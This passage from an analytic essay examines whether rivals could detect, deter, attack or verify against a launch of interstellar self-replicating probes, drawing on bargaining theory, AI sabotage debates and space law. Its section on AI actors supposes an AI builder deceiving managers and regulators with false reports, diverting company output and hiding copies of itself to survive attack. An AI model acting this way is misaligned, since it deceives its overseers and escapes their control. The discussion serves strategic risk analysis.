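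Distance would make launch preparations harder to observe and to stop. The American satellites flew a few hundred kilometres above the N1 and could photograph it repeatedly, and Israeli aircraft reached al Kibar in a single night. Israel took only about six months to confirm what it had found, decide and attack, compared with the twelve months assumed earlier for the same steps, not counting the journey to Mercury. But Israel had trained pilots and suitable aircraft ready, and a distant builder's rivals might have no equivalent.

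The biggest difference from these cases is probably the speed of growth. The American agencies updated their main forecast of the Soviet space programme every two years, which did little harm because the programme kept falling behind schedule. An industry that doubled every month would grow about 17-million-fold between two such forecasts, if it did not run out of materials or energy first. Interpreters took nine months to get from spotting the first barracks to identifying a launch complex, and in that time the same industry would grow about 500-fold. Iran's rivals had more than twenty years to try sanctions, sabotage and negotiation before they turned to open war. In an industrial explosion, rivals might have to choose between those methods immediately.

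Past restraint is the hardest part of this history to apply to an interstellar launch. Most governments that found a rival's nuclear programme did not bomb it, and they could often accept the risk because they could still deter the rival from using the weapon. A self-replicating probe would need no further decision from its owner after launch, so rivals who let it leave would have much less left to deter.

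## Would detection deter a launch or provoke an attack?

Rivals who detect launch preparations could try to deter the builder by threatening harm that outweighs what it expects to gain from launching. This could stop the launch without a fight, but only if the builder believes the threat and cares about what it would lose.

Otherwise rivals could attack. If they waited to attack preemptively, perhaps until laser satellites moved into formation, they would have good evidence but almost no time left. A preventive attack, made while the mines and collectors were still small, would be more likely to succeed but also more likely to hit an innocent project.

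### Why the two sides might not reach a bargain

War destroys things both sides value, so there is usually some deal that both would prefer to fighting. Suppose the builder has a 30% chance of winning a war over a prize worth 100, and each side would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. On average, the builder would end up with 20 and its rivals with 60. Any deal that gives the builder between 20 and 40, and its rivals the rest, is better for both.

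Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational governments would miss such a deal, and found two convincing reasons. One is that each side knows things about its own strength that it has reason to hide or exaggerate. Before Japan and Russia went to war in 1904, Japan understood its army's strength much better than Russia did. But Russia would not have believed Japan's claims alone, and if Japan had explained how it planned to win, it would have given away its advantage. Good telescopes could reduce this problem in space, because the size of an industry is hard to fake.

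The other reason is the commitment problem. A builder that is growing stronger can promise to share the stars, or not to launch at all, but once it is much stronger it will have a reason to break its promise and nobody will be able to stop it. Its rivals may therefore fight now, even though both sides would prefer an enforceable deal. In Fearon's account, the rivals fear the peace terms they would later have to accept, so they may fight even if they don't expect the builder to attack them.

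He describes this with a model in which two sides divide something worth 1 in every period. The builder's chance of winning a war is p₁ in the first period and p₂ in all later ones. A war costs the rivals c, and they value the next period at δ times the present one. They do better by attacking at once if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Suppose the builder's chance rises from 30% to 90% and δ is 0.9. The left side is then 0.51 and the right side only 0.01c. Holding the whole prize for ever is worth 10 to the rivals, so attacking gives them 7 minus the cost of the war. Waiting gives them less than 2, even if the builder concedes everything in the first period. The formula needs adjusting for very costly wars, because the builder cannot demand more than everything. With that adjustment, the rivals would attack unless the war cost them more than 6, or 60% of everything at stake. Fear of a terrible war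 restrains them less than one might expect, because the builder could later use that fear to demand more.

Rivals have more reason to attack if the builder gains strength quickly. If they discount the future by 5% a year and the builder takes 23 years to reach its full strength, δ is about a third. They would have no reason to attack, provided the builder gave way on everything until it reached full strength. If the same change took one year, δ would be about 0.95 and they would have a strong reason to attack.

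Better surveillance would not solve the commitment problem, which arises in the model even though both sides already know everything relevant, and it might make war more likely. *Peaceful Uncertainty* drops the usual assumption that governments can foresee changes in power and instead has them estimate those changes from past and present strength. In its model, commitment problems still cause wars, but fewer than the standard models predict. Rivals who are unsure whether a builder's growth will stall might wait to find out, but if they had measured its doubling time precisely, they would know when their last good chance to attack was coming.

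### When an attack would look worthwhile

In its simplest form, the condition for attacking is

p × L > C

where p is the probability that the suspicion is right, L is what rivals would lose if the project succeeded, and C is the expected cost of attacking, including retaliation. Rivals pay C whether or not the project is innocent.

A more realistic version is

p × f × (s − w) × L > C

Here f is the fraction of L that the builder would really take, s is the chance that an attack now would work, and w is the chance that rivals could still stop the project if they waited. This leaves out the losses from acting later.

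In an invented example, L is 100 and C is 20, which could represent a one-in-five chance of a war as bad as losing everything. Suppose 5% of large space projects are launch preparations, and the rivals' analysts flag about 90% of the real ones and 5% of the innocent ones. Among 1,000 projects, they would raise 45 correct alarms and about 47 false ones, so p, the chance that an alarm is correct, is about 49%. If an attack would certainly stop a real launch and waiting would certainly lead to the loss L, the expected benefit of attacking after an alarm is 49, well above C.

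| Change to the example | Probability that the suspicion is right | Expected benefit of attacking | Better choice at a cost of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 49 | Attack |
| False alarms about 20% of innocent projects | 19% | 19 | Wait, narrowly |
| Builder would take only half | 49% | 24 | Attack |
| Attack works half the time | 49% | 24 | Attack |
| Builder takes half and attack works half the time | 49% | 12 | Wait |
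| Attack works 90% of the time now and 60% later | 49% | 15 | Wait |

The last row shows why fast growth is dangerous. Rivals have a good reason to collect more evidence if they will probably still be able to stop the project next year, but a short doubling time removes that reason. A failed attack could also make the builder launch early or hide the rest of its work, in which case C would be higher than 20.

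Schelling (1980), an economist who studied nuclear strategy, gave a similar condition in *The Strategy of Conflict*. A side should attack only if the odds that the danger is real exceed the loss from attacking wrongly divided by the loss from wrongly holding back. In the original example, rivals lose 20 by attacking an innocent project, and they lose 80 more by ignoring a real one than by stopping it. The ratio is one to four, so they would attack if they were more than 20% sure the danger was real. If the builder would take only half and the attack had only a 50% chance of working, they would have to be 80% sure.

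### Hidden preparations

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) argues that most large, rapid changes in the balance of power come from military investments that a government chooses to make. In its model, peace prevails if rivals can observe this choice perfectly, because the threat of a preventive war deters the investment. If a government might escape detection, it may be tempted to invest in secret and reveal the result once it is too late for rivals to stop it. The rivals know this, so they may attack without conclusive evidence.

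If this argument is right, better visibility calms both sides. For a rough estimate of how much visibility is needed, suppose a builder gains G from a launch that nobody stops and loses K if rivals catch it. The risk of being caught deters the builder if the probability of detection is greater than G/(G + K). If G is nine times K, rivals need a detection probability above 90%. Four independent surveys, each with a 50% chance of success, would give them 94%.

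However, two conditions in the model may not hold for a launch. Rivals must be able to carry out their threat after they detect the work, and they may be unable to if industry doubles every month. The builder must also be able to give up the investment. A company that expands its orbital data centres becomes better able to launch a probe even if it doesn't want to, and it could avoid this only by giving up a profitable business.

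### The fear of a surprise attack

Fearon illustrates preemption with two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. They can't build trust through repeated dealings, because the loser of the first round dies. In his model, no peaceful division of the prize is stable if the advantage of striking first exceeds the two sides' combined losses from war. For example, if striking first raised one side's chance of winning from 30% to 80%, and each side lost the equivalent of a fifth of the prize by fighting, no peaceful division would be stable, because the 50-point advantage would exceed the combined loss of 40% of the prize. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages are often large enough to cause a war by themselves, and thinks preventive motives matter more. Powell (2006) traces preemptive and preventive wars to the same basic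 mechanism.

Smaller advantages might still be dangerous if each side's fear fed the other's. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) examined whether rational players could frighten each other into war this way. His example is a householder who meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either might shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

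The answer depends on how they respond to danger. Let peace be worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack h, a simultaneous attack 0, and being the victim −h. If both know the basic chance P that the other will attack without good reason, each holds back as long as

P < 1 − h

If h is one half, each side can tolerate a risk of up to 50%. Knowing that the other side is also worried doesn't change this. If the risk exceeds either side's limit, both attack.

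Fear builds up when each side becomes willing to act on weaker evidence of an attack. A side that does this is less likely to miss a real attack but more likely to respond to a false alarm, which puts the other side in greater danger and gives it a reason to lower its own standard of evidence. Interceptors that fire within seconds of an alarm would have this effect. So would a builder's plan to launch whatever probes were ready at the first sign of an attack, because rivals who knew of the plan would want to attack even earlier.

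Whether visibility helps depends on what the other side can see. Schelling wanted each side to be able to see that the other was not preparing an attack, but he warned that inspectors could also expose weapons that depended on concealment, or notice that an epidemic had disabled the crews. In space, rivals would be reassured to see that a builder had no launcher, but an exact map of the builder's power stations and the launcher's completion date would give them targets and a deadline.

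Even a correct warning might not help for long. Schelling pointed out that forces cannot stay on their highest alert indefinitely, so an attacker may wait until the defenders are tired. He suggested using the alert for urgent negotiations, with proposals worked out well in advance.

### Why deterrence would be difficult

Rivals would first have to decide what to forbid, and no natural threshold separates an acceptable mine from an unacceptable one. A builder can always double its capacity once more and argue that little has changed. By the time rivals object, they are asking it to stop something it is already doing. Schelling considered this harder than preventing someone from starting, because it often means punishing the other side until it gives in. Rivals would have an easier task if they announced a limit before anyone reached it.

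Rivals may not know a builder's intentions, and a hostile builder can pretend to cooperate until it is strong. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a response short of war, limited containment by the declining side. Containment reduces what a hostile power gains by pretending, so cooperation becomes better evidence of good intentions. In the model, this is enough to avoid a preventive war even when the balance of power changes greatly, unless the two sides' goals are known to conflict. For a launch, containment might mean restricting exports of critical parts and placing spacecraft near the builder's mines. But rivals would need time to learn from the builder's response, and they might not have enough if the builder grows quickly.

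Some people may value the stars without limit, which makes L infinite. Even then, rivals shouldn't necessarily attack on the slightest suspicion, because a war could also destroy their own chance of reaching the stars. Although p × L exceeds any finite loss, the possible loss from attacking is also infinite, so only the probabilities matter. Rivals should attack if p × s is greater than r, the probability that attacking would keep them from reaching the stars. With a 49% suspicion and an attack that works half the time, they should hold back if r is above about 24%.

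A builder willing to accept destruction at home would be the hardest to deter. Schelling compared nuclear deterrence to an exchange of hostages, because each side can destroy the other's population. A self-replicating probe carries some of what its builder values out of its rivals' reach. If a builder valued a future among the stars 100 times as much as everything at home, and had no other way to get it, it would accept certain destruction at home for any chance of success above 1%.

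The builder might also doubt that its rivals would retaliate, since destroying its home would not bring the probe back and could start a wider war. Schelling's answer to such doubts was a threat that leaves something to chance. Rivals would take steps that make the crisis harder to control, without having to claim that they would certainly start an all-out war. The risk of losing control could frighten an ordinary government, but it would have little effect on a builder that had already accepted the loss of its home.

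### What might hold both sides back

Most governments probably care far more about the present than about distant stars. A 0.1c probe would take 44 years to reach Alpha Centauri, and at a discount rate of 5% a year, a benefit that far off is worth about 12% of the same benefit today. Rivals who think this way have little reason to risk a war over one small probe. They would still worry about a huge power supply near the Sun, because it could threaten them much sooner.

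The two sides could also agree to divide the stars. Fearon doubts that wars happen because the stakes are impossible to share, since governments can usually offer payments or link one dispute to another. Stars should be easier to share than a throne because there are many of them. The obstacle is again commitment, because once the builder had become dominant, it would have little reason to keep a promise of stars in the next century.

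A builder could reduce that problem by handing over something valuable now. Fearon notes that a rising state may gain by transferring some of its new strength, because this can prevent an attack. European powers sometimes allowed their rivals compensating gains for this reason. The builder could give its rivals working collectors, or carry their replicators on its own probes. If settled star systems are easy to defend, rivals could keep what their replicators claimed without relying on the builder's goodwill. But they would have to make sure that the builder had not sabotaged the replicators.

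### When rivals would launch too

Rivals may find it easier to launch their own probe than to stop someone else's, because they wouldn't have to find the builder's machinery, get past its defences or start a war. If the first probe is slow, they may also have decades to send a faster one.

Suppose that in the earlier example a matching launch costs 5 and would save half of what the rivals stand to lose. If they are 49% sure of their suspicion, the launch's expected net benefit is about 19. An attack that is certain to work is better, with an expected net benefit of about 29, but the matching launch is better if the attack has less than about an 81% chance of working. The matching launch also looks better if a mistaken attack could lead to nuclear war, and it may still be useful if the suspicion is wrong, because the rivals may want the stars anyway.

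The threat of a matching launch could deter a builder that wants everything, because it would no longer expect to have the stars to itself, but it would not deter a builder content with a single star. For the threat to work, the rivals' launchers must also be able to survive an attack. Schelling made a similar point about missiles, using the example of a country that needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an enemy whose own missiles each have a 50% chance of destroying one. The enemy would need just over 200 missiles to defeat a force of 200, but more than 2,400 to defeat a force of 800.

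A matching launch might need only one surviving launcher. If an attack had a 90% chance of destroying each launcher, independently of the others, rivals with 22 launchers would have a 90% chance of keeping at least one. Several sides with many small, scattered launchers could therefore be more stable than two sides with one large launcher each, although every side would be close to launching.

A matching launch is most likely when rivals already have a space industry, a small probe is enough, and they learn of the project too late for a reliable attack. It is less likely when the builder is about to dominate the solar system, because a probe on its way to another star would not protect the rivals at home. It would not help rivals who object to anyone settling the stars, because in their view a second launch would add to the damage.

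## Would the contest be settled on Earth before anyone prepared a launch?

Rivals can deter a builder, attack it or launch a matching probe only if they are still strong enough. By the time anyone can send a probe to another star, one country, company or AI system may already dominate the rest. No independent rival would then be left to watch the preparations or stop them.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

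Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that a country could reach that position without fighting anyone. He calls the post speculative and sets aside whether other countries would use force to stop the leader.

Economies now grow roughly exponentially, so if two of them have the same doubling time, the richer one stays ahead by the same ratio. Davidson thinks this could change once AI and robots can do every kind of work. A country could then turn its output into more labour, which would produce more output, and growth would keep speeding up. He illustrates this with the equation

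Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, Y(t) is its output after time t, and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so the larger economy always grows faster.

The next table applies the equation to two blocs that don't trade with each other and start with 60% and 40% of world output.

| Growth of the larger bloc | Its output | Smaller bloc's output | Larger bloc's share |
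|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 2-fold | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 10-fold | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 100-fold | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |
| 1,000-fold | 60,000 | 120 | 99.8% |

The equation cannot hold forever, because it gives infinite output after a finite time. Davidson thinks the leader's output would eventually have to double every couple of years for this to work, and he finds doubling times of weeks plausible for very advanced technology. He notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much. AI researchers seem more open to the idea. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a 2023 survey in which more than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Both views are forecasts,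 since nobody has observed such an economy.

The leader also needs more than half of world output. If it had less, everyone else could trade with each other and outgrow it as one larger bloc. The United States has about 25%. Davidson suggests it could reach about 70% if it repeated Britain's eightfold gain during the industrial revolution. He probably means something like an eightfold increase in the ratio of American output to everyone else's, which would give 73%, because a 25% share can't itself grow eightfold. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

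Cutting off trade would hurt the leader too, because no country makes everything it needs, especially advanced chips. But if every country's output fell to a third, the leader would keep the same share of the world total, and fast growth would soon make up the loss.

Davidson takes the spread of technology more seriously. Countries behind the frontier can copy what the leader had to invent, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. American companies would want to sell AI services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. If an American AI system showed German workers how to build better robots in a German factory, those robots and the next ones built would be in Germany. To prevent this, a government would have to block many profitable sales and stop spies and hackers. Davidson thinks a small group that had seized power, or an American-led bloc trying to outgrow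 authoritarian countries, might do this, but he is unsure whether it would work.

Davidson's other argument concerns unclaimed resources, especially sunlight in space. A country with 60% of world output might take only 60% of these, so its share would not rise. But claiming them could still make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose better technology gives a country 90% of world output. Its rivals would catch up once it ran out of things to invent, unless it had already claimed 90% of the solar system. Whether a country could take more than its share depends on how much it gains by arriving first, which he leaves open.

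### How much could be left to decide in space?

Jordan Stone's warning about secret Dyson swarms is part of a broader model in which one actor might take control of the future at three stages. It could dominate Earth with AI or self-replicating machines, then the solar system with a Dyson swarm, and finally the galaxy with interstellar probes. He guesses that the long-term future is about 70% determined on Earth and 30% in the solar system, with only a "rounding error" left for the galaxy. The galaxy's share is so small because whoever controls a swarm could stop others from leaving, and if several actors shared the Sun's energy, they would probably stop any one of them from taking the whole galaxy.

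These weights are Stone's personal judgement and don't directly measure how likely a launch is. They also apply better to a large launch than to a small one, because someone could send a single probe while the contest on Earth continued.

Davidson replied to Stone that Earth may have enough room for growth to settle the contest without anyone going to space. The numbers support him on the amount of room. If energy use rose in step with output, it would have grown only from about 0.01% to 0.6% of the sunlight reaching Earth by the time the larger bloc in the table had 98% of output. But that room matters only if growth speeds up as he expects and technology doesn't spread. If both blocs instead grew exponentially at the same rate, the larger one would keep its 60% share of output however much they grew.

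A commenter on the same essay argued that self-replicating industry would start a race on Earth in which no capable side would let another begin a year ahead. Waiting a year would be like the United States deciding not to grow for a century. A one-year delay would leave a side half as large as its rival if industry doubled yearly, and about 1/4,000 as large if it doubled monthly. Everyone with the technology would therefore have a strong reason to start at once, but that doesn't help those without it. Stone answered that a weaker actor could overtake the leader by moving into space early, perhaps because it already had mines there or because the others were too busy competing for survival on Earth.

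The side that lost the race on Earth could probably still power a launch, if it had the technology and the winner let it. The smaller bloc in the table ends up with a fifth more output than the whole world had at the start. A laser launch of a one-tonne probe would need about 3.6 terawatts of electricity for a month, roughly a sixth of the energy such a bloc would use.

Nuclear weapons partly determine whether the winner on Earth could forbid a launch. Some analysts worry that very advanced AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles or build a near-perfect missile defence. Rendall and colleagues report that James Fearon, a theorist of war, thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts even by a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people in nearly every field). If he is right, a state with a tiny share of world output could still deter an invasion, and several independent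 actors might survive long enough to compete over the stars.

### Sabotaging a rival's AI

Governments might interrupt the race on Earth before anyone wins it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that a state would try to disable a rival's AI project before it produced superintelligence, because the rival could use the AI to dominate everyone else or lose control of it and put everyone in danger. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Ways to disable a project range from secretly sabotaging the training of an AI model to physically attacking data centres.

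Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) stress in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that MAIM, unlike the mutual assured destruction its name recalls, relies on acting first and does not need retaliation. The clearest trigger would be AI systems that carried out AI research with no people involved. States would discuss such triggers in advance, agree on steps of escalation, and avoid protecting their data centres so heavily that rivals saw it as a threat.

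If the threat of sabotage worked as a deterrent, it would probably delay the industrial explosion and leave several powers able to compete, so they would face the launch problem later. If it failed, the first side to build superintelligence might have no serious rivals.

Critics doubt that states could carry out the threat. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, is the best-known critique. Mazarr restates it in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, arguing that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the most advanced projects need data centres too large and hot to bury easily, that many AI companies have poor security, and that powerful states could block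 the supply of the best chips for months or years. These points are good evidence that sabotage could do damage, but they don't show that a government would risk a war to try it.

A threat may also fail to deter because a rival that stops its programme voluntarily loses about as much as it would in an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some states might race anyway, but think the threat would still slow them by making them spend money on protection. They think it would also expose those states' intentions, since a state that hardened its data centres and refused to negotiate would look hostile.

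The critics disagree about how quickly one side could pull ahead, and nobody has tested the estimates in this debate. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether either side could get far enough ahead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. David Abecassis worries instead that automated research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before rivals could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months to years, and that a state that automated its research could turn a small lead into a huge one.

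*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formal model to show why fear of a disaster might not restrain an AI race. In a nuclear standoff, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is greater than

V* = [I + (1 − π)D]/π

where π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage if it fails, and I is the cost of acting. If I is 1 and D is 100, the prize must be worth more than about 102 when the strike has a 50% chance of working, and more than 910 when it has a 10% chance. Greater damage makes both sides more cautious. In the paper's AI race, a side that waits does nothing to reduce the danger, because its rival may build the dangerous AI anyway. The damage then drops out of the calculation, so even the prospect of a far worse disaster would not make either side wait. A reliable way to sabotage the rival's project would change this, since a side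 could then lower the risk without racing.

Hendrycks and colleagues have not revised their paper since April 2025. RAND researchers published alternatives in 2026 that put less weight on attack. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps and to reach different fields at different times, so that no single moment would make one side supreme. He proposes that the two powers promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, keep investing, and make their societies and data centres harder to damage. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favour resilience over winning the race or slowing it down.

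Mazarr's plan gets its resilience partly from hiding and dispersing data centres, which conflicts with each side's effort to learn as much as possible about the other. If both sides succeed at hiding, neither will know whether the balance is still safe. The gradual change he expects would also leave more independent powers in place when space industry begins, which makes a contest over a launch more likely.

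### Are data centres easier to watch than space industry?

A large data centre is much easier to find than a mine in space. One that used a gigawatt and covered a square kilometre would give off about 1,000 watts per square metre, compared with roughly 390 from ordinary ground at 15°C, although its cooling system would carry much of that heat into the air. A satellite could examine it from a few hundred kilometres away, while a telescope near the Earth might have to observe a mine from 150 million kilometres away.

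Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that chips, computing power and data centres are poor guides to AI progress, because a better algorithm can achieve the same result with less of all three. He points to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which surprised senior American officials and needed much less infrastructure than leading American models. A government could also overestimate a rival by mistaking chips stockpiled for an ordinary cloud service for evidence of a race to superintelligence. Arnold also warns that there would be many laboratories to watch, and that a country spying on a rival to check its progress could also steal its methods.

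| | Data centres | Space industry |
|---|---|---|
| What rivals can measure | Buildings, chips, electricity use | Heat, collector area, traffic |
| What they would struggle to see | Algorithms and the AI's real abilities | The project's purpose and the design of the probe |
| Warning before the critical stage | Days to years, depending on the forecast | Often several doublings, but perhaps none for a small probe |
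| Time for an attack to arrive | Almost none for a cyberattack, minutes to hours for missiles | Three days to the Moon, 3.5 months to Mercury |
| What survives an attack | Copies of the AI and the methods used to make it | Designs, stockpiles and any sites the attackers missed |

Rivals could judge a large swarm more easily than an AI project, because much of the swarm's danger comes from its size, which determines how much heat it gives off. A clever algorithm couldn't produce a planet-sized set of collectors overnight. A small launch is more like an AI breakthrough, because it depends mostly on the design of a machine that might weigh only a few grams or kilograms.

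The two problems would merge if companies moved much of their computing into orbit, as SpaceX plans to do. Rivals could then see the power supply, but would have to work out whether it was being used to run ordinary software, train a dangerous AI or prepare to drive lasers.

Hendrycks and Khoja compare sabotaging AI with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison should worry supporters of either kind of attack, because inspectors could not verify where Iran's highly enriched uranium was after the 2025 strikes, and copies of an AI model would be far easier to hide.

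### What changes if the actors are AI systems?

States might delegate the monitoring of space, and perhaps the decision to attack, to AI. An AI system that nobody controls could also win the contest, instead of any government. Rendall and colleagues treat this loss of control as the new danger in an AI race, in addition to the familiar dangers of losing and of starting a war. An AI system that dominated Earth could launch at any time, unless other AI systems with different aims were strong enough to stop it.

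Over long distances, faster decisions would help rivals only in a narrow range of cases. In the earlier example of a response sent to Mercury, removing a three-month political decision turned failure into success only if industry's doubling time was between 23 days and six weeks. Rivals would have time to decide if growth were slower, and the journey alone would take too long if it were faster. Quick decisions would matter much more over shorter distances, such as in an attack on a rocket leaving Earth.

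Delegation has a precedent in the Soviet "dead hand" system, which automated part of the decision to launch nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think weaker states that are losing ground might find such systems attractive. They also point to extensive evidence that opponents can manipulate advanced AI systems. A builder might therefore fool the AI that analysed a rival's telescope images, or a third party might trick it into reporting launch preparations that did not exist.

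An AI builder could be better at deceiving people too. It could produce consistent false accounts, design documents and business plans for a mining company, and it would need few human staff who might reveal the truth. A site run entirely by machines might have no one who could supply inside photographs like those that exposed Syria's reactor. But the heat would be just as hard to hide, and rivals might learn to manipulate the AI into revealing secrets. No AI system has run a secret industrial project in space, so this scenario is based on known weaknesses.

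Rendall and colleagues suggest that advanced AI might let countries make binding commitments. That would address the commitment problem, because a rising builder could hand control of its launchers to an AI system that was certain to keep the builder's promise to share the stars. But the same system could also bind the builder to a threat, such as launching every finished probe if anyone attacked. Rivals would also have to be sure that the system controlled all the launchers and that nobody could later replace it.

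If an AI were building the probe, threats might have less effect on it than on a state. An AI can copy itself, so it could put one copy on the probe and hide others on Earth. Destroying its data centre would not necessarily destroy it, and bombing the country where it was built might not harm anything it valued.

A company's own government would have the best chance of noticing its work early. Davidson considered how a single company might outgrow the rest of the world, which would probably be hard to hide. If it started with $1 trillion of factories and machines and doubled them every month, after nine months it would have $512 trillion, compared with about $400 trillion for everyone else. He thinks this is unlikely, partly because the government would have very strong security reasons to step in. Davidson first expected a doubling time of about a year once AI could match people, but later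 came to see much faster growth as more plausible.

A hidden launch would require far less. An AI that already ran a company's satellites and factories could divert some of their output and write the reports that managers and regulators relied on. The government could still compare those reports with independent measurements of electricity, heat and traffic, and it could shut down data centres on its own territory. Both advantages would weaken once the AI had its own computers and factories in space.

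Foreign rivals would then have to work out whom to blame. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants playing senior American officials responded to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to identify the attacker. The exercise shows what concerned the players, but a real government might behave differently. If rivals wrongly blamed the state where the AI's company was based, they might attack a government that wanted to stop the launch as much as they did.

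## Could an agreement not to launch be verified?

If several powers are still independent when space industry begins, they could agree not to launch, or not to launch yet. Each would need evidence that the others were complying. Existing space law provides very little such evidence, because governments wrote most of that law in the 1960s and 1970s with satellites and Moon landings in mind.

### What present law requires

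The main text is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Article II makes outer space "not subject to national appropriation by claim of sovereignty", by use or occupation, or by any other means (United Nations, 2002). A state therefore could not lawfully claim Alpha Centauri as its territory. But Article I makes space "free for exploration and use by all States", and under Article VIII owners keep whatever they land or build on a celestial body. The first arrival could therefore fill a star system with its own factories without claiming any territory.

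Under Article XI of the Outer Space Treaty, parties agree to report the "nature, conduct, locations and results" of their space activities, but only "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable". A builder could easily decide that disclosure was not practicable. Article XII opens installations and vehicles on the Moon and other celestial bodies to visitors from other parties, "on a basis of reciprocity" and with reasonable notice. Rivals could therefore visit an asteroid mine, though a builder might refuse a state with no base of its own to open in return. The article does not cover free-floating structures such as solar collectors, laser satellites or a coilgun in orbit around the Sun.

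Two other articles help a little. One requires states to authorise and supervise their companies' activities in space. The other lets a state that expects "potentially harmful interference" from someone else's project ask for consultations, but neither article lets it veto the project.

The Registration Convention, in force since 1976, requires states to register objects they launch "into Earth orbit or beyond". They must give the United Nations the date and place of launch, the basic orbit and the object's "general function", a term vague enough that a builder could describe a laser satellite as a data centre. The deadline is only "as soon as practicable", so a probe could be far away before anyone read the entry. It is also unclear whether the duty covers a craft that robots build from asteroid rock and release on the spot.

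The Moon Agreement of 1979 is much closer to an inspection treaty. Each party may check that the others are complying, and the right to visit does not depend on reciprocity and covers craft orbiting the Moon. The agreement also applies to other bodies, but only those "within the solar system". The United States, Russia and China never joined it.

The 1967 Outer Space Treaty bans states from stationing nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in space, and the Moon Agreement has a similar ban. But these treaties and the Registration Convention do not ban self-replicating cargo, or limit how fast a craft may leave the solar system or how much power its launcher may use. In *The Outer Space Treaty Won’t Save Us From Ourselves*, the astronomers Barentine and Venkatesan (2026) add that the Outer Space Treaty, which has 118 parties, has no real means of enforcement and no way to settle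 disputes conclusively. They still consider it the best option so far. Any party can leave the treaty on one year's notice, and in that year an industry that doubled every month would grow about 4,000-fold.

### What a new agreement might limit

A new agreement could ban departures, cap launch capacity, delay launches until an agreed date, or permit them under conditions. The table compares these rules using rough judgements.

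| Rule | What the parties must measure | Smallest violation that matters | Is remote sensing enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on departure | Speed of everything leaving the Sun, and cargo sent to the outer solar system | One self-replicating probe | Often for the launch itself, but not for small preparations |
| Cap on launch capacity | Power, width of laser arrays, length of barrels, exhaust speed of engines | One launcher that could send one probe | For large structures, but not for scattered lasers or idle engines |
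| Delay | The same as for a ban, plus the size of each side's industry | A head start that a faster probe cannot make up | Perhaps while probes are slow |
| Permission with conditions | Hardware and software of each approved probe, and any unapproved departures | One altered probe, or one that leaves without approval | No |

A ban on departure would need a speed limit, because five spacecraft are already leaving the solar system and threaten nobody. Voyager 1, for example, travels at about 17 kilometres a second and would need some 77,000 years to cover the distance to Alpha Centauri. The ban would also have to cover self-replicating cargo within the solar system. Otherwise a builder could keep within the speed limit by sending a self-replicating factory to the Kuiper belt at 20 kilometres a second, and then prepare the fast probe there, where telescopes near the Earth are least useful. The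 factory's trip would take less than ten years.

A cap on power would be fairly easy to verify from waste heat, but hard for industry to accept. Launching a one-tonne probe by laser in a month takes about 3.6 terawatts of electricity. Spreading the launch over a year and using larger optics would reduce that to about 300 gigawatts. SpaceX already has permission for satellites with a combined peak power of up to 250 gigawatts, so a cap low enough to prevent the launch would leave little room for a second company.

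Limiting the launchers themselves would interfere less with ordinary business. A laser array that pushes cargo to Mars needs optics less than a kilometre across, compared with about ten kilometres for the month-long interstellar launch. The limit would have to cover laser power as well as size, because a one-kilometre array with ten times the power could still bring a probe with the same sail to 0.1c, even though its beam would stay focused over only a tenth of the distance.

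A delay might be easier to verify at first than a permanent ban. If someone cheats by sending a 0.1c probe to Alpha Centauri, the others have decades to launch a faster probe that could overtake it, so they mainly need to detect the departure and work out the destination. If the probe travels at 0.99c, they have 16 days at most. So the agreement would become harder to verify as technology improved, and everyone would have more industry ready for a race when it expired.

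### Ruling out a single one-tonne probe

To be confident that nobody can send a one-tonne self-replicating probe to another star at 0.1c, the parties would have to check every way of launching it.

Rivals could rule out a coilgun by telescope, because its barrel would be far too long to hide. A laser array made of separate satellites would require inspection visits, but perhaps not many. If each satellite had 250 kilowatts of power, a year-long launch would take about 1.2 million of them, each with a laser of roughly 125 kilowatts. Lasers that carry data between satellites typically use a few watts. Even if only 1% of a constellation had the stronger lasers, inspectors who examined 300 satellites at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. They would have to return often, because robots could refit the satellites between visits.

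A rocket would be harder to rule out, because it needs no launcher. With the fusion engine that Armstrong and Sandberg assume, a ship of about 11 tonnes could accelerate one tonne to 0.1c and stop it at its destination. With an engine as good as the one in the Daedalus design, the ship would weigh about 2,400 tonnes. Either ship could look like a freighter until it left. If the smaller one took a year to reach full speed, its exhaust would carry about 75 gigawatts, which telescopes could probably detect. But it would be moving fast enough to leave the solar system in about four hours.

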